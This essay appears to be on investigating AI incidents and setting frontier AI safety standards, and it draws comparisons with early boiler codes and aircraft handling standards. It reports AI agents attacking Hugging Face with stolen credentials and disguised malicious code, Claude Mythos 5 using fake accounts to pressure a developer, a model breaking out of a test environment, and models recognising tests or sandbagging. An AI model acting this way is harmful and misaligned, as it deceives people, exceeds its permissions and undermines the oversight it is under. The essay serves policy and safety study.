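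The researchers also had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. An early chart omitted a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. In another case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious. When the researchers asked for a second review, another copy of Sol suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

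Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", and Greenblatt joked about a "slop-vestigation". Sol, which did the analysis, had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers were relying on copies of a model they were investigating. They found no sign that it lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed. Without it, they could not have learned nearly as much in six days. With more time, they could at least have had people check more of its work, or given the same transcripts to a model from another company.

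A harder problem is that no theory links a particular reward in training to what a model does months later in an unfamiliar situation. By 1954 engineers knew enough about metal fatigue that, once they had found the crack in the Comet, they could explain why it had grown and how to prevent another. The closest equivalent to the Comet's water-tank test would be METR's proposed experiment of removing some of the training data and training the model again. This could be very expensive for a frontier model, and only the developer has everything needed to do it.

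The three researchers worked out in about three weeks what the agents had done and, with less certainty, what they were trying to achieve. They also identified conditions that made the attack more likely, such as impossible tasks and a server that all the agents shared. OpenAI's explanation of how training led to the attack is still a hypothesis.

### Governments and witnesses

The clearest example of a government inquiry is Australia's Rapid Review of the health website incident, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Piper Alderman, these include considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. The recommendations mainly address what companies must tell the government, and much less why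 the agent acted as it did.

The review also recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. A parliamentary committee wants to limit how the government can use a voluntary report against the company that made it. This is similar to the immunity that persuaded American pilots to send reports to NASA. The government did not mention this protection when it announced its planned AI law.

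The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry. Unlike METR, it can compel a company to produce documents. But its job is to decide whether a company has broken the law, which gives the company good reason to respond through its lawyers.

Investigators also need employees who will speak to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation found the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before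 safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, but an outside investigator needs to hear from people who disagree with their managers. Without a law that protects witnesses, the employer decides how to balance these needs. OpenAI has not broken off relations with METR. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses.

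### A public investigator or one run by the companies

The usual model for a public investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. It can investigate without being invited and can demand evidence. Airlines, manufacturers and unions lend it specialists to help establish the facts, but the board's own staff analyse those facts and its members decide the probable cause. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot fine anyone or make rules. People suing for damages cannot use the board's reports in court, which gives companies one less reason to be evasive.

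An AI version would solve the problem of access. It could have followed the agents past 13 July, looked at the training records and interviewed staff under legal protection. It could also have compared OpenAI's incident with similar ones elsewhere without asking each company's permission.

Expertise would be difficult to find, though. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is about seven times the yearly budget of the US government's centre for testing AI models. The computing for METR's six days at OpenAI would have used 4% of the centre's yearly budget. A major NTSB investigation also tends to take a year or more, by which time a frontier developer may have replaced the model several times. In aviation, the NTSB deals with this delay by publishing preliminary facts within weeks, and METR suggests something similar for AI.

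A body run by the developers would have the money and the engineers, and could probably start the same week. But it would need to see how the failed model was trained, which companies least want their rivals to know. The members would also have a stake in the findings. They might be too hard on a competitor, or too ready to blame bad luck if their own models had the same fault. Even in good faith, people who build things in the same way can miss the same flaw, as the Comet's makers and certifiers did.

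For serious incidents, the most promising arrangement seems to be a mixed one, in which a public body would have the legal powers and the final say, and would bring in non-profit researchers and the developers' own engineers. A joint industry body could still investigate near misses, where a company has less to lose by being candid and speed matters more than a definitive answer.

Both kinds of investigator must first learn that a failure has happened. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told the New York Times that he couldn't be sure the July incident was unprecedented, because reporting is voluntary. He wants to make reporting compulsory and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. In Europe, existing reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried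 out most of the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

A duty to report only attacks on other companies would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone until a week after Hugging Face shut them out. A duty to report any agent that gets onto the internet without permission would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the attack. This broader duty would also produce many reports of trivial cases that somebody would have to read.

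## How engineering standards were written before the theory was known

When investigators can't yet explain a failure, a joint body can wait for an explanation or write rules without one. Engineers have often written rules without one, as they did for steam boilers and later for how an aircraft should handle, when they understood only part of what could go wrong. Both sets of rules were useful, but those engineers had advantages that AI developers may not have.

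### Three kinds of standard

A design standard specifies how a product must be built. For example, it might require a boiler's shell to be half an inch thick. Whoever writes the standard needs evidence that boilers built this way have lasted, but doesn't need to know why. That evidence is worth much less for a boiler that is far bigger or runs at a far higher pressure.

A performance standard specifies a measurable result and lets the maker choose the method. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues) describes it as a goal, often with a threshold that the firm must stay above or below. A boiler, for example, might have to hold one and a half times its working pressure in cold water without leaking. Makers are free to find better designs, but whoever writes the standard has to know which measurement indicates safety. That can take more understanding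 than copying a design that works. A boiler may pass the cold-water test with a small crack that grows each time the boiler is heated.

A process standard governs how a firm does its work. It might require a boiler's owner to train the crew, log the water level and arrange a yearly inspection. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, conclude that such rules can be effective when firms differ widely and regulators can't easily monitor the results. However, people disagree about what good management is. Writing a process standard takes the least knowledge of the product, but an inspector still has to judge whether a firm's precautions are any good. If nobody can judge that, the firm may produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

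### The boiler code

By 1890, more than 100,000 boilers supplied steam heat in the United States, and over 2,000 boilers had exploded during the 1880s. Insurers acted before most state governments. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if one exploded. By 1885, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was considering uniform ways to test boilers, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, but it had no rules for building boilers.

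On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The factory used the old boiler as a backup during maintenance on a newer model. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* describes how the boiler shot up through three floors and the roof, and burning coals and broken gas lines set fire to the collapsing building.

C. E. Roberts, a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, said he had found no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover" (J. F. Ahern, *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel*, 2015). Roberts was not neutral, since his company's business was inspecting and insuring boilers. But if he was right, inspecting the same kind of boiler more carefully would not have been enough, and the rules had to change how makers built them.

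A second factory explosion followed in Massachusetts the next year, and the state passed a boiler law in 1907. Manufacturers had called the idea "needless government interference", and ASME helped overcome their objections. A five-man Board of Boiler Rules drafted the requirements. (ASME's histories disagree on whether the state or ASME set up the board.) The board's first document was only three pages long. It limited boiler pressures, to 25 pounds per square inch for cast iron, and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets.

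Manufacturers soon had a reason to want more rules, as long as the rules were the same everywhere. Other states and cities were beginning to write their own, so a boiler legal in one state could be illegal in the next. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, a boilermaker himself, appointed a committee to write a uniform code. It included boiler and steel manufacturers, professors and an insurance engineer. ASME published the code in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. Invention & Technology calls it the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers.

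The code combined all three kinds of standard. It specified which joints to use, set a pressure test for the finished boiler and required inspections during construction. ASME could not force anyone to follow it, but states and cities gradually wrote it into law, and insurers' inspectors checked boilers against it. In 1919 the states' chief inspectors formed a national board to apply it consistently.

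Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though engineers were raising steam pressures. The code very probably helped, but it's hard to say how much. Steel was improving, owners were scrapping their oldest boilers, and many factories were starting to buy electricity instead of making their own steam. States also adopted the code at different times, and insurers had already spent years inspecting some of the boilers it covered.

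### What a factor of safety covers

The centre of the code was a short calculation. The pressure inside a cylindrical boiler tries to split it lengthwise into two halves. Take a ring of the shell one inch long. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the ring's diameter, and the plate resists at two places, one on each side. Setting the two forces equal gives the pressure at which the shell should burst:

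*burst pressure = plate strength × plate thickness × joint efficiency ÷ radius*

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam divided by the strength of the solid plate. It is less than one because the rivet holes remove metal.

Suppose a new boiler's steel breaks at 55,000 psi, its plate is half an inch thick, its seam is 80% as strong as the plate, and its radius is 30 inches. The burst pressure is then 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 30, or about 733 psi. The 1915 code divided this figure by a factor of safety, which was five for new boilers, so the owner could run this one at no more than about 147 psi.

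Engineers had found in practice that a safety factor of about five covered most of what they didn't know about a particular boiler, such as whether its steel was weaker than the mill had stamped on it or rust had thinned its plate. They did not derive the number from a theory of how boilers fail. If this boiler's steel were 10% weaker than stamped, its plate had rusted from half an inch to three-eighths, and its seam were only 70% as strong as the plate, it would still hold about 433 psi, nearly three times its working pressure, so its owner would be safe from these faults without knowing about them.

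The margin protects much less against a failure that the formula leaves out. If the water runs low, the fire can heat the exposed plate until it glows. At around 1,300°F (700°C), steel keeps only about a fifth of its strength, so the whole margin is gone and the boiler can burst while the gauge reads normal pressure.

Cracks can defeat the safety margin in a similar way. Makers of older boilers often overlapped the edges of the plates and riveted through both. The resulting shell is not quite round, so each rise in pressure bends the plate slightly at the seam. Over the years, this can start a crack under the overlap, where an inspector can't see it. Such a crack would fit Roberts's description of the Brockton defect, though that doesn't prove it was the cause. Doubling the factor of safety would slow the crack but not stop it. The code instead banned overlapping lengthwise seams in shells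 more than three feet across and required makers to butt the plates together between two straps, which keeps the shell round.

The ban on overlapping seams is a design rule that compensates for something a calculation leaves out. The people who wrote it didn't need a theory of how cracks grow, but they had to have seen enough cracked seams to know where the danger was. Engineers had no such experience with the brittle steel of wartime cargo ships or the metal fatigue in the Comet's cabin, and the margins in their strength calculations did not prevent failures in either.

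### From pilots' opinions to numbers

Aircraft designers, by contrast, had a theory of stability but didn't know how much stability to aim for. In 1911 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan published equations for how an aircraft moves after a disturbance. A designer could in principle use them to find out whether an aircraft was stable, meaning that it would return to steady flight by itself after a gust. But a very stable aircraft resists the pilot's controls as well as gusts, and the equations could not show how much stability a pilot wanted.

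*How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, a 1988 article in *Invention & Technology* by the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, describes how designers settled this question. Several successful aircraft of the First World War were unstable, including the Curtiss Jenny, in which thousands of Americans learned to fly. In 1921, after two years of flight tests for the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), Frederick Norton and Eddie Allen wrote that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable machine from an unstable one. But by 1935 almost every expert thought some stability was essential. Flights had become longer and more tiring, landings were faster, and pilots often had to fly on instruments or take a hand off the controls to work the radio.

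Designers still had only advice such as "stable, but not too stable", which nobody could test. *What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) dates the search for proper specifications from 1918 to 1943. For much of that time it went badly. Norton resigned in 1923 after a quarrel over a wind tunnel. His successors collected Navy pilots' handwritten comments on about 20 aircraft, but these were sketchy and contained no measurements. NACA cancelled the project in 1927.

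Edward Warner, an aeronautical engineer, restarted the work in 1935. United Airlines had hired him to help specify a new four-engine airliner, the Douglas DC-4, and he needed requirements he could put in a contract. He asked airline pilots, manufacturers' engineers and researchers what made an aircraft pleasant or dangerous to fly, turned their answers into draft specifications, and asked NACA to find out whether these qualities could be measured. NACA approved the project in January 1936.

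NACA's engineers first tried the draft on a small Stinson cabin aircraft, in about 20 hours of flying. Soule's *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1940) reported that the method basically worked but that most of the suggested limits were unreliable, because there was too little data on what counted as satisfactory. For example, Warner required each slow rise and fall of the nose after a disturbance to take at least 40 seconds, but the Stinson's took less than that at every speed up to 140 miles per hour.

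Robert Gilruth, a young engineer who joined NACA in 1937, took over the testing with Melvin Gough, a test pilot who also had an engineering degree. They worked roughly like this:

1. Fit an aircraft with instruments that record its speed, acceleration and rotation, the position of each control and how hard the pilot pushes or pulls.
2. Have skilled pilots fly a fixed list of manoeuvres.
3. Ask the pilots what they think of the aircraft.
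4. Repeat this with aircraft of very different types, and look for measurements that separate the ones pilots like from the ones they don't.
5. Set a limit where opinion changes, and drop any measurement that makes no difference to the pilots.

The instruments mattered because pilots are poor judges of how hard they are pulling on the controls. In a NACA experiment with mock controls, their estimates were off by as much as 50%, too low for small forces and too high for large ones.

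By 1941 the team had fully tested 16 aircraft, from light planes to a bomber with a wingspan of about 150 feet. Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* set out the results. NACA circulated a version in 1941 and published the report in 1943. The search had taken about 25 years, of which the final, organised effort took only about five.

The best-known requirement is for stick force per g. In level flight, the wings carry the weight of the aircraft, which engineers call 1 g. In a tight turn they may carry two or three times as much. Gilruth measured how much harder the pilot had to pull for each additional g. He set the limit at 6 pounds per g for fighters, because pilots found anything above that heavy, and at 50 pounds per g for transports and heavy bombers, which don't manoeuvre all the time.

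He also set a lower limit, so that a pilot couldn't break the aircraft by accident. In any aircraft, it should take a steady pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the structure was designed for. A fighter designed for 9 g can pull 8 g more than in level flight, so the force has to be at least 30 ÷ 8, or about 4 pounds per g. Its designer therefore had to aim for between 4 and 6 pounds per g.

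For rolling, the pilots' opinions turned out to follow a quantity that none of them would have named. As an aircraft rolls, each wing tip traces a corkscrew through the air. The angle of the corkscrew, in radians, is

*rate of roll × wingspan ÷ (2 × airspeed)*

Among about 20 aircraft, pilots were never satisfied with those whose wingtip speed in a roll could not reach 0.07 times their forward speed. For an aircraft with a 40-foot wingspan flying at 200 miles per hour, that means rolling at about 60 degrees per second. A designer could calculate this ratio before building the aircraft, and a test pilot could check it in an afternoon.

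Gilruth dropped the 40-second rule because pilots corrected the slow swing without noticing it, and it did not affect how well they could fly. If Warner's draft had become law without revision, manufacturers would have spent money meeting a requirement that helped nobody.

Wartime tests on British and American fighters confirmed most of Gilruth's requirements, and the US military based its own specifications on them. NACA also tried a more methodical approach, testing one Navy bomber with a series of different tails. The work was slow, and the bomber was obsolete long before the last report came out in 1946. The results also did not necessarily apply to other designs.

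### Public money and industry advice

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915 to direct research into the problems of flight. The president appointed its members, who served without pay. In 1940 its 15 members included the heads of the Army and Navy air services, the Weather Bureau and the National Bureau of Standards, as well as Orville Wright and George Mead, a former vice-president of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. Committees of specialists advised on what to study, and NACA's own staff did the research in a government laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia. The government paid for most of the research, and NACA published the results in reports that any manufacturer could use.

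Industry mainly contributed questions and aircraft. In 1937, United Airlines lent NACA a DC-3 airliner for six days to get help with sudden stalls, in which the wing loses its lift. NACA's engineers put sharp edges on part of the wing so that the controls shook before a stall, and used the same flights to collect data on handling. They also learned what airlines expected of an aircraft.

In 1938 vice-presidents of United, American and TWA sent the civil aviation regulator a joint letter calling the DC-3's flying characteristics "entirely satisfactory". NACA replied that at low speed a pilot risked a dangerous loss of control and would need considerable skill to recover, and it did not withdraw the finding. That would have been harder if NACA had depended on airlines for its budget.

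Warner's position shows a weakness in the arrangement. He chaired NACA's committee on aerodynamics while he was a paid consultant on Douglas's DC-4, and he pressed NACA to send staff to California to help test it. NACA's director, George Lewis, was reluctant because he worried that the trip would cripple his flight research section and that NACA's unpublished methods would become common property. Any fee from Douglas would also have gone to the Treasury rather than NACA. Lewis's secrecy slowed cooperation and annoyed the manufacturers, but it made it harder for one company to get the results before its competitors.

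### The case against writing standards early

An early standard can keep bad practice in use. Once a design is in the rules, makers have little reason to try another, and inspectors may reject a better one because it is unfamiliar. The 1915 ASME boiler code allowed fusion welding, in which the edges of the plates melt together, only where something else carried the load, so makers kept riveting their main seams. The restriction was probably sensible in 1915, when nobody could see inside a weld. But water seeped into the riveted seams and left behind concentrated chemicals that could crack the steel, a problem that welded drums largely avoided. ASME did not accept fusion-welded boiler drums until 1931, after inspectors had started using X-rays to find flaws in welds.

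The other danger is false assurance, where people trust a product because it has passed a test for something else. Gilruth set no requirement for spiral stability. If the pilot does nothing, almost all aircraft will slowly tip into a turn that steepens into a dive. His test pilots could see the horizon and corrected the turn without thinking. A pilot who flies into cloud and is not good at using instruments can't feel the turn, and so many have died this way that pilots call it the graveyard spiral. An aircraft could meet all of Gilruth's requirements and still do this. A rule might not have helped, since designers knew of no cure without other serious problems, but the tests could not have revealed how dangerous the spiral was for less skilled pilots.

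People who defend early standards reply that revision and inspection will correct the mistakes, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. ASME kept its committee going to answer questions and amend the text, and it says the code has grown from one book to 28. As materials, calculations and inspection improved, engineers needed less margin to cover what they didn't know, and the factor of safety for new boilers fell from five to four in the middle of the century and to three and a half in 1999.

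Some of the early writers also warned that they might be wrong. Soule labelled his numbers unreliable, and Gilruth said his might need revising. In an early manual for certifying airliners, the Civil Aeronautics Administration admitted that nobody had much experience with the new requirements and asked applicants to criticise the suggested tests.

Revision depends, though, on someone noticing the failures and on a committee willing to act on them. Inspection has a more basic limit, because inspectors can only look for faults that somebody already knows about. Steel for wartime ships broke even though inspectors had done their usual test correctly.

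### Conditions that early standards relied on

These standards covered a narrow range of uses. The first boiler code covered stationary boilers, which stay in one place and do one job, and it set a maximum pressure for each. Gilruth's requirements applied only to aircraft loaded within their permitted limits, and he set different numbers for fighters and transports. The fighter limit of 6 pounds of stick force per g depended on knowing how fighter pilots use the stick, so nobody could have written it for a machine that might be a fighter one day and an airliner the next.

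They could also see the same failures repeatedly. About 200 boilers exploded each year in the 1880s, leaving pieces of metal to examine, and insurers had a financial reason to find the pattern. Gilruth had fewer aircraft, but his pilots could repeat a bad landing or a heavy turn as often as necessary and compare it with the same manoeuvre in another aircraft the next week.

Finally, boilers changed slowly enough for the evidence to stay useful. A riveted boiler of 1915 was much like one from 1895, so 20 years of explosions were a fair guide to it. Aircraft changed much faster, from wood and fabric biplanes to metal airliners in about 15 years. Gilruth dealt with this by testing many different designs and keeping the measurements that mattered in all of them. His requirements described how an aircraft responded to its pilot, so they did not depend on its number of wings or its material.

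Even that kind of requirement can go out of date. Gilruth wanted aircraft to be stable in most flight conditions when the pilot held the controls still. Designers now make some fighters unstable so that the aircraft turn faster. Computers move the control surfaces many times a second, so the aircraft still feel stable to the pilot. Engineers could keep limits on what the pilot feels, but they needed new requirements for the computers, which can fail in ways that no test pilot of 1941 had seen.

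## What a safety standard for frontier AI can require today

Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that the early boiler and aircraft standards relied on, but companies and governments are still writing requirements for it. Most of these requirements concern how a developer organises its work, and a few set a measurable result. Hardly any prescribe how to build a model, because nobody knows a training method that reliably produces a safe one.

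### What the existing rules cover

Most rules start from a safety framework, which a developer writes for itself. In the usual method, described by Pistillo (2025) in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, the developer decides in advance which model abilities would make it too dangerous to carry on as before. These are called capability thresholds. The developer promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, and to stop if those safeguards aren't enough. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to write such frameworks. Seventeen Chinese developers have made similar commitments.

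A company can also rewrite its promises. Anthropic released a third version of its framework in early 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic now issues a risk report every three to six months, but critics object that it dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

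The frameworks, codes and laws now in use cover roughly five subjects.

| Subject | Typical requirement | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds and evaluations | Test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Process, unless the rule names a test and a score |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Block requests for help with weapons once a model crosses the threshold | Performance, if the rule says how much attack the block must withstand |
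| Documentation and safety cases | Publish the evidence and the argument that the model is safe enough | Process |
| Security | Stop a given class of attacker from stealing the model's parameters | Performance, usually with a list of design rules for meeting it |
| Incident response | Report a serious incident within a fixed number of days | Process |

Security is the easiest of these to standardise, because attackers had been breaking into computers for decades before anyone trained a frontier model. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels by the strength of the attacker they should keep out. Anthropic's framework refers to the fourth level and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

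Testers can measure the strength of a safeguard by the hours of expert work needed to get around it. British government testers found a general way around one model's safety rules within minutes, but needed several hours with a later generation. A standard could set a minimum number of hours. It would also need to require checks that the safeguard is working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed that month a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse.

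### One threshold at three companies

A common standard would need common thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all watch for the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research, since models might then improve faster than people can check them. But in the frameworks they published in 2025, each company measured this differently.

| Framework | Upper threshold for AI research | What it measures |
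|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Two average years of 2018–2024 progress within one year | Growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power and better algorithms |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An AI agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Skill, or calendar time |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Staff replaced, and cost |

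If AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies could honestly give the public different answers about whether they had reached their thresholds. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold or be close to it. OpenAI would still be far from its threshold of a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on whether any of its research teams still needed people.

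Something like this has already happened. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate is rough (about 1.3 to 3 times), and METR used a more recent baseline than Anthropic's 2025 threshold. Anthropic had also updated the threshold in August.

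In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration". A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not cross the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. The two sides seem to disagree more about what the threshold means than about the facts.

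Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons is no clearer. To test Mythos 5.2, the company had people use it on difficult biology projects and asked graders to score the results. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no project scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it.

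Pistillo cites British government advice that a threshold should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. By that test, neither of Anthropic's thresholds is ready to go into a standard.

### What a test result can establish

A good score on a test of ability proves that a model can do something, but a bad score is much weaker evidence that it can't. AISI tests hacking ability on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to break into, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke in on 3 of 10 attempts and never got through a second simulation, an industrial control system. About a month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the first simulation and 3 of 10 on the second, according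 to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI then had to build harder tests, because a test that the best models pass can't show how much further their abilities go, a problem researchers call saturation. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated too.

Ten failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). After ten straight failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 26%. Even a 1% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

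More attempts would narrow the range, but only for the conditions of the test. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it compared them, although it has used up to 100 million in other experiments. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports AISI's view that the lower limit makes comparison easier but understates what the models can do. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold could therefore test with a low token limit and still report the result truthfully.

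Anthropic warned in November 2026 that the results of behavioural tests can change with small details, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and the order of the answers. Some tests also measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who need help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company wants developers to publish their margins of error and record their test settings so that others can repeat the tests. A standard could require both now, since neither depends on understanding why models fail.

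Models also cheat. In one AISI hacking test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system, and set off a security alert. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some.

### Models that recognise tests

A model's behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if the model would behave in much the same way outside the test. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This does not prove that the model behaved better as a result, but testers who see good behaviour can no longer be sure what caused it.

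Anthropic acknowledges in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model might also "sandbag", or do badly on purpose, in a test of dangerous abilities. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a person might instruct the model to do this, or it might do so on its own to be monitored less.

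An incident in July 2026 shows how hard such results are to interpret. During one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they then examined. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were in a test, in which case their good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how they would behave outside one.

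Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

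If they are right, a standard could treat a failed test as enough to hold back a release, but a pass should only allow the developer to go on to other checks. OpenAI now combines fixed tests, which cover only known problems, with monitoring of models in use and AI auditors that search for violations. The auditors can find new faults, but their results don't show how often those faults occur in ordinary work.

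### Safety cases

Since no single test is decisive, some developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear engineers formally adopted the method in 1965. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt at something similar for AI. It concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from models acting on their own was very low but "not fully negligible".

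Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages. Its argument about misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that the developer did not intend, has eight claims. The main line of reasoning is roughly this:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use without anyone noticing.
2. The forms of misalignment that Anthropic knows about are unlikely to do great harm.
3. Severe hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely.
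4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations is also unlikely to do great harm.
5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other controls would probably stop it.

This layout lets a critic challenge one claim at a time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

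Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

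So the conclusion depends mostly on the first claim, which gets weaker as models become more capable. Any standard that accepts such an argument should give it an expiry date, or require the developer to make it again before using a more capable model, even internally.

Anthropic's February report argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Much of its evidence came from a staff survey, which METR (2026) thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Despite its weak survey evidence, the report would have met a rule that only required Anthropic to publish a safety case.

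Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), engineers who write safety cases for a living, point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in other industries a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the product is retired. AI developers tend to write theirs when a model is nearly ready for release, and argue that it is safe because they have not found it doing anything bad. An aircraft engine is safe because its makers chose its design and parts for safety, and tests are only one check on that. If a safety case doesn't start with the design, they warn, it can turn into "paper safety", a document that approves what the company had already decided to do.

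Their advice is sound but hard to follow. An engine designer knows roughly what a thicker blade will do, whereas an AI developer that removes certain documents from the training data often can't say how much safer that made the model. It would still be worth requiring developers to record such removals, because an investigator would need the record after an incident, as the inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed.

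In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit such arguments. Companies do not yet make standard claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests for this only because training taught it to. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other people can work out what good evidence looks like.

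### Certifying the process

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed a way around the measurement problem. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. The three argue that a certificate for one model's score on one date is worth little, because benchmarks saturate, test results come without margins of error, and the system changes between measurements. In their proposal, a standards body would instead certify how a company works and how it continuously monitors its models. The body would also state openly that its early findings are provisional, and revise its methods as the science improves.

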